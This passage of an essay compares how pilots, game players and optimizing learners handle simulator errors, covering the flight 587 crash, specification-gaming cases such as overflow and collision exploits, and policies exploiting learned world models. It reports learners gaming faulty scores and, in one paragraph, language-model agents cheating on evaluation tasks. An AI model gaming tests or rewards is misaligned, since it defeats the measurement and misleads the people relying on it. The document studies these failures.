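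The place of the final test mattered even more. When trainees were tested in a simulator with the same motion as in training, the benefit of having trained with motion was 1.19. When they were tested in a real aircraft, it was 0.10 and not statistically significant. The experiments also differed in their tasks, equipment and other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it looks rather like a reality gap, because training with motion helped a lot in the simulator and hardly at all in the aircraft. If so, it counts against the view that people take away only the realistic part of a simulation.

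Newer evidence from real aircraft is scarce. Neal and colleagues found 26 transfer experiments on aeroplanes from 2004 to 2018, only ten of which were true transfer studies. They found none from 2019 that met their criteria.

### Whether pilots notice the artifacts

None of these results shows that pilots perceive an artifact and discount it. A few experiments recorded what pilots noticed, which was surprisingly little. When the Volpe researchers invited comments on the simulator, very few pilots mentioned the motion, although some of those who flew without it rated the simulator's cues as worse. In a simulated Fokker 100 airliner, pilots reported feeling motion 86 per cent of the time when the cockpit was not moving sideways, rolling or turning, and only one identified the motionless condition every time. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues attribute this to vection, the illusion of movement that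 comes from watching a scene flow past, as when a passenger's train seems to leave but the neighbouring one is moving.

Trainees can fail to notice even motion in the wrong direction. AVweb describes a 1976 experiment on initial flight training in which the simulator's banking motion was reversed at random. No participant noticed anything unusual, even when asked directly. The participants were beginners with little experience to compare it with, so the result is weaker evidence about airline captains.

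Pilots may tolerate bad simulator motion because flight training teaches them to distrust their sense of motion. The inner ear stops registering a long, steady turn, and when the pilot levels the wings it gives a false sensation of turning the other way. Instructors therefore teach pilots to trust their instruments over their bodies. This habit filters out motion errors by discounting bodily sensations in general, whether or not they are accurate. It would not protect against an error in the simulated aerodynamics, because that error would appear on the instruments, which pilots have learned to trust.

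Few studies directly compare how pilots handle the controls in simulators and in aircraft, and their results disagree. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues cite a 2004 study at Delft University of Technology that found only slight differences between a Cessna Citation jet and its simulator, though only one of the pilots flew both. They also cite a 1978 paper on a Harrier simulator, in which Hall observed that pilots adopted some unrealistic control strategies that later flying had to correct. And they warn of a "simulator mind set", in which pilots relax or do things that would be unacceptable in an aircraft. Hall's observation counts against the claim that experienced pilots recognise odd simulator behaviour as false, but it is what one would expect if pilots correct such habits in the real aircraft.

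To test this properly, researchers would have to add a fault to the simulated flight model that makes some manoeuvre easier than it really is, give pilots enough practice to discover it, and then watch them fly the real aircraft. The transfer literature seems to contain no such experiment. The researchers would also have to ask pilots who never used the fault whether they had recognized it or had not found it. Pilots who used it in the simulator but not in the aircraft would have distinguished the simulator from the aircraft without filtering anything out. Only pilots who found the fault, recognized it as false and declined to use it would support the strong version of this view.

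## The case that people learn and exploit simulator errors too

Those who doubt that pilots are especially good at filtering out simulator faults attribute the difference between pilots and optimizing learners to circumstances. They argue that three things determine whether a trainee learns behaviour that works only in the simulator: whether the reward lies inside the simulation, how many attempts the trainee gets, and what the trainee already believes about the real system. If they are right, people who care about the simulation's own score and have unlimited attempts should search for its faults, much as an optimizing learner does. Pilots should also pick up false habits wherever they know too little about the real aircraft to notice that the simulator is wrong. The most closely studied evidence for this second prediction is an airliner crash.

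### A roll that nobody could stop

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin about a minute and a half after takeoff from John F. Kennedy airport in New York. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the first officer, who was flying, overloaded the fin by pushing hard on the left and right rudder pedals in turn.

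The rudder is a hinged surface on the fin that swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots use it mainly to line up with the runway in a crosswind and to fly straight after an engine failure. They roll the aircraft by turning the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings.

The first officer had taken American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program (AAMP), a course on recovering from extreme attitudes. The airline began developing it in 1996, after a review found that loss of control was the leading cause of large-airliner accidents. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told the pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them of wake turbulence, the swirling air a large aircraft leaves behind. The instructor then pressed a button that made the simulated aircraft roll about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other. To make sure the aircraft rolled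 that far, the simulator disabled the wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed, then restored them over 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know that the simulator did this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

A real A300 would have behaved differently. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60. A real aircraft also responds to its controls from the start, and pushing hard on the rudder at high speed produces a violent response. The simulator could not reproduce the sideways forces that would have warned the pilot of this. Its pedals also moved too far, because the software exaggerated how much the control cables stretch. At 240 knots, pedal travel in the aircraft should stop at 7.9 degrees, but pilots who pushed fully in the simulator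 reached between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees, and some felt no stop.

In December 2002 the NTSB had six pilots fly the exercise repeatedly. On the first attempt all six turned the wheel fully and added some rudder. They then tried four prescribed methods, which ranged from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every method, so the pilots could learn almost nothing from it about how much rudder they needed. All six still doubted that partial wheel without rudder gave them enough control.

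### Seven seconds on flight 587

Flight 587 met the wake of a Boeing 747 twice. At the second encounter it was flying at 240 knots and banked 23 degrees to the left for a turn. The wake alone would have rolled it about 10 degrees further. The first officer turned the wheel sharply to the right and pushed the right pedal. He then pushed left, right, left and right again, each time as far as the rudder would go. The reversals increased the sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel through the air. About seven seconds after the first push, the load on the fin reached roughly twice the maximum its designers expected in service, and the fin broke off. If he had stopped at any moment before that, the aircraft would have straightened itself.

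The exercise is one possible explanation for why he carried on. In the simulator, the wake rolled the aircraft slightly one way and then violently the other, whatever the pilot did. On flight 587, the wake rolled the aircraft slightly to the left, and his own inputs then rolled it hard to the right. If he expected the simulated sequence, he could easily have thought the wake caused the second roll and pushed the opposite pedal. The captain also seems to have blamed the wake, since he was still saying "get out of it" after the fin had broken off.

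The investigators made a weaker claim about the simulator exercise than about the classroom training. In finding 8, they state without qualification that AAMP ground school, the classroom part of the course, "encouraged pilots to use rudder to assist with roll control". In finding 9, they say only that the simulator exercise "could have caused" the first officer to hold an exaggerated view of wake turbulence, to associate it with aggressive recovery techniques, and to develop control strategies that would produce a very different response in flight. Ivey is equally tentative in *Operational Factors*, his slides for the board's final meeting, where he writes that disabling the controls "may have conditioned use of rudder".

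An earlier incident justifies the caution. A captain who flew a Boeing 727 with the first officer between 31 August and 2 September 1997 recalled that the first officer responded to a wake by pumping the rudder pedals "1-2-3, about that fast", and afterwards insisted that the AAMP had taught him to do so. The first officer had attended AAMP ground school that March but did not have his first AAMP simulator session until November, so the simulator cannot have given him the habit, though it may have strengthened it over the four sessions he completed before the accident. The account also rests largely on the captain's memory, because the flight engineer on the same trip did not recall the incident.

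### What American Airlines and others disputed

American denied that it had taught pilots to use the rudder this way. Its chief pilot had written in 1997 that the airline did not advocate "rudder first" or "rudder only", and a course video included a warning that jamming on full rudder was how to enter a spin. Its manager of simulation engineering said that the rolling and pitching exercises had stayed within valid simulator data and that the airline had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. Both statements may be true, but they do not answer the criticism of the bank exercise, because pilots can learn a false lesson from a simulator with good rudder data if the exercise disconnects the rudder.

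*American Airlines, Airbus Position for Flight 587 Final Hearing* quotes the airline's submission, which blamed the crash on "a design-induced, adverse APC event". APC stands for aircraft-pilot coupling, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other until the motion is out of control. There was evidence for this. The A300-600 had the lightest rudder pedals of any airliner the investigators compared, and a given pedal movement had twice as much effect at 250 knots as at 165. At the speed of flight 587, the pedals reached their stops after about 30 per cent of the movement available on the ground, so the first officer may have thought he was using less than a third of the rudder. FlightGlobal's *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident* reported that scientific studies released during the inquiry appeared to put most of the blame on Airbus's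 design. Airbus blamed the AAMP and negative training in simulators.

The final report attributed the fatal loads to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs", and listed the rudder design first and elements of the AAMP second as contributing factors. Two of the five board members, Carol Carmody and Richard Healing, wanted the AAMP listed first. They pointed out that the rudder system had caused no concern in about 16 million hours of testing and operation until an AAMP-trained pilot flew it. In *case study american airlines 587*, Albright defends the course as excellent but says that pilots without a firm grasp of the basics can easily misunderstand it.

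These explanations are compatible, since sensitive pedals could have made it easy to act on a false belief learned in training. How much the simulator contributed remains uncertain. American employed more than 12,000 pilots by 2002 and taught the AAMP during initial and recurrent training, yet the 727 captain said he had never seen another pilot respond to a wake in this way. The exercise evidently did not produce the habit in everyone who flew it, although few of those pilots can have met a wake that would have shown whether they had it.

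### Absorbing an error and exploiting one

Even if the simulator did mislead the first officer, he did not exploit its error. A learner exploits an error when its search keeps a behaviour because the error raises the score. The first officer had no numerical score to raise, and he did not search through possible inputs for one that gave him an advantage. His instructors chose the exercise, the airline had disabled the controls on purpose, and he had no reason to doubt what he saw. At most, he came to believe something false about the aircraft and acted on it in good faith. That can lead to behaviour that is unfit for the real aircraft, just as exploiting an error can.

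Caring about the real aircraft does not protect pilots from absorbing a simulator's errors. A pilot who wants the best result in the real aircraft still has to choose actions using an estimate of that result, and training on the simulator's errors makes the estimate wrong. The pilot then does the wrong thing while sincerely trying to fly well, and wanting it more would not help.

How far the estimate moves depends on what else the pilot knows. As a crude illustration, suppose a pilot gives every experience equal weight. For a pilot with a thousand experiences of how real aircraft respond to the control wheel, four misleading simulator sessions would make up 0.4 per cent of the evidence. For a pilot with only one experience of a hard rudder push at high speed, the same four sessions would make up 80 per cent. The first officer had flown the A300 for 1,835 hours, but the NTSB concluded that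 large rudder inputs at high speed lie outside most airline pilots' experience, so those hours had given him little to check against what he learned about the rudder in the simulator.

People with the right knowledge did object to parts of the course. In May 1997 one of American's managers warned in an internal memorandum that some of the airline's simulator training did not accurately replicate the aircraft and was "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. The following month, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote that simulators were especially inaccurate at large sideslip angles and that pilots might draw the wrong conclusions from them. Neither was writing specifically about the bank exercise, but their warnings support a limited version of the filtering view, in which people recognize simulator errors in the areas they know well. The airline's ordinary pilots had to rely on the course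 for that knowledge.

Training for only a few trials does little to protect people from absorbing a simulator's errors. A reinforcement learner would hardly change its policy after four episodes, but a person can learn a rule from a single demonstration, especially when an instructor explains it. The previous section counted the instructor among the pilot's protections, but the instructor can also pass on the error. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) found that other airlines' courses in recovering from extreme attitudes had shortcomings similar to American's.

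The two problems also need different fixes. Explaining an error may be enough to correct a false belief that a trainee has absorbed, but it doesn't help when someone is exploiting the error on purpose, because that person already knows about it. After the accident, American's instructors put the simulated aircraft into an extreme attitude, froze it there and discussed the situation before handing over control. They also stopped describing the exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet. A 2016 US rule later tightened the requirements for simulators used in such training.

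### People who play for the simulation's score

Competitive video game players are much closer to a learner's position. Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, and many of their categories allow any trick that the software permits. In *Super Mario 64* (1996), the program limits Mario's speed when he long-jumps forwards but not when he long-jumps backwards. By repeating the backward jump on a staircase, a player can build up enough speed to get past stairs that are otherwise endless until the player has collected 70 stars. Nintendo removed the trick from a version it sold in Japan in 1997, but speedrunners went on using the earlier versions.

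A cartoon game does not imitate a real system, so the missing speed limit is a simulator error only in a loose sense. But the players behave as the rival view predicts. They know that nobody can really run through an obstacle by jumping backwards, and they do it anyway because it gives them a faster time. Anyone who races simulated cars for lap times has the same incentive. If the tyre model gives extra grip at a pressure that would ruin a real tyre, a driver who wants to win should choose that pressure until the developers correct the model or the organizers forbid it.

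People occasionally try such a trick in the real world. In October 2022 the racing driver Ross Chastain needed to gain places on the last lap of a NASCAR race at Martinsville, Virginia. He pressed his car against the outer wall and kept the accelerator down while the wall guided him round the final bend. He passed five cars and qualified for the championship final. Chastain told reporters that he had done this in a video game as a boy and had not known whether it would work in a real car. Because it did, it was not a simulator exploit in the sense used here. NASCAR announced before the next season that it would penalize the move. Chastain knew the idea was doubtful and tried it once, when he had a great deal to gain.

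These cases show that people will use faults in simulated physics when doing so improves their score. They do not show how often players find such faults or how many attempts it takes, and none of the players was training for a job in the real system. The table compares their situation with those of an airline pilot and a reinforcement learner.

| | Airline pilot | Competitive player | Reinforcement learner |
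|---|---|---|---|
| Location of reward | Mainly in real flight, partly in simulator checks | Inside the simulation | Inside the simulation |
| Number of trials | A few sessions a year | Thousands for a dedicated player, with discoveries shared among many | Often millions |
| Prior knowledge | Strong for ordinary flight, weak for rare emergencies | Knows how real objects behave, but has no reason to act on it | Usually none beyond the simulator and the score |
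| Supervision | An instructor, who may not know about the error | Organizers who can ban a trick and developers who can remove it | A designer who sets the reward and may inspect the result |

### Whether scale makes a difference in kind

Those who blame optimization can accept all of these cases and still hold that learners are different, first because learners run many more trials than people do. No pilot and few players will ever make enough attempts to stumble on a one-in-a-million fault. If the difference is large enough, they argue, it changes which errors matter. An airline can concentrate on the errors its pilots will meet in the syllabus, but the designer of a learner has to worry about errors that no human user has ever seen.

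This argument is good for pilots but weaker for players, because players share their discoveries. A thousand people who each made 20 attempts a day would make 7.3 million in a year, which is within the range of a learner's training run. Once one player publishes a trick, the rest can copy it, much as successful variations spread through an evolving population. People also search less blindly than either calculation assumes. A player who suspects that a program never checks backward speed can test that directly.

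The second part of the reply is that human players learn the rules of the game separately from the rules of the world and know which is which. A speedrunner who uses a collision fault to pass through walls in a game still expects real walls to be solid. A policy trained only in a simulator has learned a single set of rules, and it applies them unchanged when engineers install it in a robot. Changing the number of trials would not give the policy this distinction or take it away from the player. The difference here lies in what the trainee knows, as the rival view maintains, but nearly every person has this knowledge and nearly every such policy lacks it.

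Flight 587 shows the limit of that advantage, because a person can keep the two sets of rules apart only by knowing where they differ. The first officer knew he had trained in a simulator, but nobody had told him that the simulator had disabled his controls.

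## What learners have exploited in evolved creatures, robots and games

The first officer of flight 587 may have learned a false lesson from a simulator that his airline had altered on purpose. Optimizing learners, by contrast, usually exploit faults that nobody knew about until the learners' behaviour exposed them. Researchers have reported such cases since the 1990s, and the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues includes many of the best-known ones. The same few kinds of fault recur, and they differ in how easily a learner finds them and in whether a person would have been at risk.

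### Time steps and arithmetic

Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy because Euler's method is least accurate for fast motion. Nick Cheney and colleagues later encountered a less direct version of the problem when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used short time steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and long steps for bodies with few. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps and therefore larger errors to exploit.

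When the simulator's time steps were long, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor between steps before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out, and the robots used the energy from these pushes to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In a simple contact model, a cell falling at speed v can sink up to vh into the floor during a step of length h. If the floor then pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, it gives the cell up to ½k(vh)² of energy, which quadruples when the step length doubles. A real floor would have taken that energy from the cell as it sank, but the simulator applied no force during that step, so the push added energy to the simulation.

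Anyone who checked this simulator with a large robot would have missed the fault, because the simulator used short time steps for large robots. Its accuracy depended on the robot's shape, and selection for speed favoured the shapes it simulated least accurately. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

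In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the equipment that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without straining the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does after 99,999. The simulator then recorded no force on the aircraft, and therefore no strain, so the controllers received a perfect score.

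In Feldt's case, evolution found the overflow quickly by braking harder and harder, so this fault didn't take millions of trials to uncover, unlike the kind described earlier. A human engineer would still have been unlikely to find it, because someone who knows roughly how hard an aircraft can brake has no reason to try a force thousands of times greater. Consistent with the rival view, the engineer would have missed the fault mainly because of prior knowledge, and much less because people run few trials.

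### Contact and collisions

Collision code decides when two bodies touch and what force to apply, and mistakes in it often allow movement that real physics would not. Sims's jumpers got their height from such mistakes. In NERO, a 2005 video game, players train simulated robots that evolve as the game runs. Players can put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers removed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

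In 2019 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders later exploited the simulated contact physics to force the ramps out of the arena. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when its feet were off the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. A real person standing on a box cannot push it across a room, since any push on the box also pushes the person the other way. The agents' movement violated this principle, Newton's third law, though the collision code may have worked perfectly during these rides.

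### Physics that the model leaves out

William Punch searched for low-energy carbon structures using an energy model supplied by physicists, and the search placed every atom at a single point. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same place, and he ran the search again. It found very low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues describe the energy model as well vetted, and it may have been accurate for any arrangement a physicist would think of trying. The second exploit is more worrying because it suggests that fixing one fault may only lead the search to the next most rewarding one.

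A simulator error can also make a task harder. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to control a simulated robot arm in a newly modified simulator, and the search took five times as long as before. The modification had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The same motion might have worked on a real arm with a broken motor, so it isn't a simulator exploit, although it would be unnecessary on an arm with a working motor.

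Evolved designs can depend too much on their test conditions even when there is no simulator. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits directly on a reconfigurable chip and rewarded them for telling two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. When he disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit, performance fell. Testing on one chip at one temperature is like training in the single simulator of the earlier derivation (n = 1). The search could not separate the chip's general features from its accidental ones, because both were the same in every trial.

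### Games and robot benchmarks

A team at the University of Freiburg applied a simple evolutionary method to Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. The method exploited two bugs. In one, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it and collected points for the kill. The game failed to count the agent's own fall as a lost life, so the agent could repeat this until the time limit. In the other, the agent completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the platforms started to blink and the game did not go on to the next level. The agent could then collect points almost without limit, which raised the highest score achieved by such programs from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

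People had played Q\*bert for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the second bug. According to the previous section, a community of players who share discoveries can match the number of trials in a learner's training run. This case suggests that matching the number may not be enough to find the same bugs, because human players concentrate on moves that seem sensible. The evidence is weak, though, because a player could have found the bug without telling the developers. Q\*bert also does not imitate a real system, so its bugs are simulator errors only in the loose sense that applied to *Super Mario 64*.

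Robotics researchers often compare learning methods on standard simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. One is the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged runner rewarded mainly for forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Lambert and colleagues used agents that learn their own model of MuJoCo and plan their actions with it. Researchers usually choose the many settings of such agents by hand. The team automated the choice, and a tuned agent scored so well on the half-cheetah that it broke the simulation. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Lambert attributes exploits like this to over-optimization, in which a simulator's odd features allow powerful behaviours that its makers never intended.

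Automatic tuning adds a second search on top of the agent's own learning. Each trial is a complete training run, and the tuner keeps the settings that produce the highest score. If some settings make an agent more likely to reach a fault that raises the score, the tuner will favour them, even though it has no access to the agent's individual actions. A researcher who tries 50 settings by hand and publishes the best result is selecting settings in the same way.

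Lambert also observes that the gap between simulation and reality prevents some exploits from working on physical robots, but that for a program that acts only on other software, the simulation may be the reality. In a similar case in 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far from the centre. Its opponents enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Because the trick worked in real matches, it was not a simulator exploit by the definition used here.

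### Policies trained inside learned world models

People can inspect and repair the code of a hand-written simulator, but the errors of a learned world model are spread through a neural network and tend to be worst in situations that its training recordings did not cover. *RENEW* (2026) uses the term "model exploitation" for exploits of these errors.

The standard example is *World Models* by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018). They trained a network to predict a game based on *Doom*, in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. An evolutionary search then trained a controller entirely inside the network's predictions. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. A temperature setting controlled how random the predictions were. The table compares the controllers' average scores inside the model and in the real game.

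| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player averaged about 210 in the game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures appeared almost unbeatable in the model but were no better than random in the game. Exploitation was only part of the reason. At low temperatures the imagined monsters often failed to shoot regardless of what the controller did, so nearly any behaviour would have scored well and the controller had little to learn from. But Ha and Schmidhuber also saw controllers exploit the model by moving in ways that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. The controller that did best in the game was trained at a temperature of 1.15, which made the model harder than the game.

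More recently, *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) measured exploitation as it developed. Kieto trained policies inside a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes, and tested each new version in the real game against its built-in opponent. Two training runs reached about 30 wins in 60 games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. They collapsed again after each reset, nine times in total across both runs. One run's learning rate was six times the other's, but this did not change how many updates passed before a collapse.

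Nothing Kieto measured inside the model gave a useful warning. In the slower run, real wins correlated only weakly with reward in the model (0.23) but strongly with the number of enemies killed in real games (0.84). The policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave heroes too much experience for safe activities, and the reward included a penalty for dying, so avoiding combat scored well in the model. When Kieto removed the penalty, the collapse came about ten updates later, so the modelling error and the penalty had produced the problem together.

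The model had seemed accurate when tested on games like those in its training data. It predicted the right number of destroyed towers, and 71 per cent of the falls it predicted happened. When a policy trained in the model later played the game, the model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred, and only 29 per cent of those it predicted happened. A test on the original recordings would have revealed neither problem, because the policy's play led to situations that the recordings did not cover.

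In the legged-robot networks described earlier, a policy can score higher in the model yet behave worse outside it. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the three policies that fell in every physics episode had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the network that the system's original researchers released had an imagined return of only 2.07, yet it fell in just 10 per cent of episodes. The networks' failure to predict falls probably explains much of this. Even when given the true sequence of states before a fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases. These tests used a hand-built physics simulator, so the policies' behaviour on a real robot remains untested.

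One failure in that project came from the reward rather than from false physics. For another of its networks, the reward included a penalty for entering situations where the network's predictions were uncertain. The penalty outweighed anything the policy could earn by walking, so the policy learned to end each imagined episode as soon as possible, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

Learned models that predict camera images can produce much stranger physics. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, using a model built from 16.5 hours of recordings. In one exploit, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the predicted box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed away from the box, and the box slid towards it.

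Amigo and colleagues then searched for such exploits on purpose. They ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and retrained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, and the final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. As with the carbon atoms, one repair was not enough, but here repeated repairs eventually produced a policy that worked.

Long training runs in a video model are especially risky for two reasons. First, the model predicts each new image partly from its own earlier predictions, so a small mistake can grow. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that policies may learn to exploit the resulting false events. Second, each update moves the policy further from the behaviour in the recordings. In several comparison runs in *PlayWorld* (2026), policies partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward in the model but were poor or even nonsensical in reality.

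### Accurate models of policies that nobody trained in them

Other recent studies report that learned world models predict robot performance very well. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a model on eight control policies whose success rates in a physics simulator ranged from 29.3 to 85 per cent. The model ranked all eight in the correct order and was off by at most seven percentage points. In *WoVR+* (2026), success rates in a learned model and on a real robot correlated at 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy, with 120 runs of each combination in both settings.

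These results are compatible with the exploits, because the policies were fixed before the tests and had not been trained in the models being tested. The simulation optimization bias arises only when a search selects the policy by its simulated score. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls closed-loop exploitation "the most stringent reliability test", since a policy trained inside a model is optimized against that model's predictions. A model that ranks ordinary policies correctly may therefore still be a poor place to train new ones.

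Models can also underrate or overrate fixed policies. The model that *PrimeSim* used for comparison underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. In *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline models tended to show the task as completed when the robot had failed to grasp the object, and their predicted success rates were wrong by 12.92 points on average. A learner can exploit a model that shows failed grasps as successes by earning reward without doing the task.

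Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how common such exploitable errors are in a widely available robot world model. They altered recorded action sequences in which a robot had succeeded, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered versions in a physics simulator to see which ones failed. They then tested the world model on the confirmed failures. In three of four groups of tasks, it predicted success (a value above 0.5) for 79, 66 and 55 per cent of them.

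In the fourth group the figure was only 2.5 per cent, but the model was no better at recognizing failure there, since it also scored 99.7 per cent of the successful sequences as failures. Across the four groups, its values separated success from failure no better than chance. In tests on a physical robot arm, a different model, trained further only on successes, predicted success-like images for 27 of 30 failed attempts. No policy trained against these predictions, so the results measure how much room for exploitation the models leave, but not how often a learner would find and use it.

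### Faulty scores and cheated tests

Some learners exploit faulty scoring even when the physics is correct. *CriticHack* (2026) separates this from simulator error by training robot policies on the same drawer task with the same learning algorithm but different rewards. When a neural network judged the robot's success from images, successes became more frequent, but so did failures in which the robot handled the wrong object. With a correct reward, only the successes increased. The physics was the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the difference.

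This distinction is harder to apply when a learned world model also supplies the reward. If the model predicts that a failed grasp succeeded and rewards it, both the physics and the scoring are wrong, much as with the carbon model. Better recordings of failed grasps might correct both.

Language-model agents can exploit the software environments in which researchers test them, and can do so often enough to dominate the measurement. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published estimates of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. These environments do not simulate physics, so the cheating belongs with faulty scoring rather than with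 the exploits of robots and evolved creatures.

### How often learners exploit simulator errors

The collection by Lehman and colleagues cannot be used to estimate how often learners exploit simulator errors. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Many of the 32 are also not exploits. Some are legitimate solutions that the researchers had not expected, such as a six-legged robot walking on its elbows when the task was to keep its feet off the ground.

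The selection of cases is probably biased in both directions. It favours spectacular cases over routine experiments in which evolution produced what the researchers wanted, but it also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. A simulated robot that walks a little too well because the floor has too much grip looks normal, and its designers may never learn why the real robot is slower. Based on professional judgement rather than a count, Lehman and colleagues think badly chosen fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in their field. That would make faulty scoring a more frequent problem than faulty physics.

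The studies of learned world models give some failure rates, but each covers only one project. All three rebuilt legged-robot networks produced policies that fell in every episode, and both of Kieto's early runs collapsed repeatedly. These projects set out to examine unreliable models, so their failure rates may be higher than those of ordinary projects. A fall also isn't always evidence of exploitation, since a policy can fall because it has learned too little.

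Training in an imperfect learned model can still improve a policy. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a video model predicting a successful grasp where the real robot fails, and argue that reinforcement learning will exploit such errors. They also tested WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies in a learned model without special protection against these errors. On one real robot arm, it raised successes from 46 to 58 in 90 attempts. On a second, noisier arm, successes rose only from 14 to 17, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the policy remained vulnerable to the model's errors. However, three extra successes could easily be chance, and all three tasks on the second arm were already hard for the original policy.

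## Pilots and learners in the same simulated dogfight

In most of the exploits described so far, no person attempted the same task, so it is hard to say what a person would have done. The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 come closer to a direct comparison, because pilots and optimizing learners fought each other in the same simulated aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, held the trials to test whether programs could learn dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams spent less than a year developing agents to fly a simulated F-16. In August 2020 the agents fought each other, and the best one then fought an Air Force pilot.

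### What the simulator rewarded

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source flight model. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2023) describes the simulator's rules and the agent that Lockheed Martin, a defence company, entered in the trials. An agent received the state of both aircraft and set its own controls 50 times a second. The state included the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise.

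Each aircraft had only a gun, and the simulator did not model its bullets. An aircraft simply lost health for as long as it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone, 2 degrees wide, that extended from the opponent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500.

The table applies this formula at four distances. The last column shows how far from the target's centre the nose could point and still score, because the edge of the cone is one degree from its middle.

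| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Permitted aiming error (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 52 |

A second of accurate aim at 500 feet was therefore worth two and a half seconds at 2,000 feet. A fight ended when one aircraft ran out of health, or in a draw after 300 seconds. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet also lost.

The formula has no term for direction, so a second spent nose to nose with the opponent scores as much as a second spent behind it at the same distance. Pilots, however, learn to prefer the position behind, where the opponent cannot shoot back. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 700 feet per second, or about 480 miles an hour. They cross the scoring zone in about 1.8 seconds, and an agent that keeps its nose on the target throughout does 0.89 units of damage. If an undamaged aircraft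 has one unit of health, a single perfect pass nearly destroys it. About 64 per cent of that damage comes in the last 1,000 feet of the zone, so an agent that turns away at 1,500 feet misses most of the points it could have scored.

### Five fights to nil

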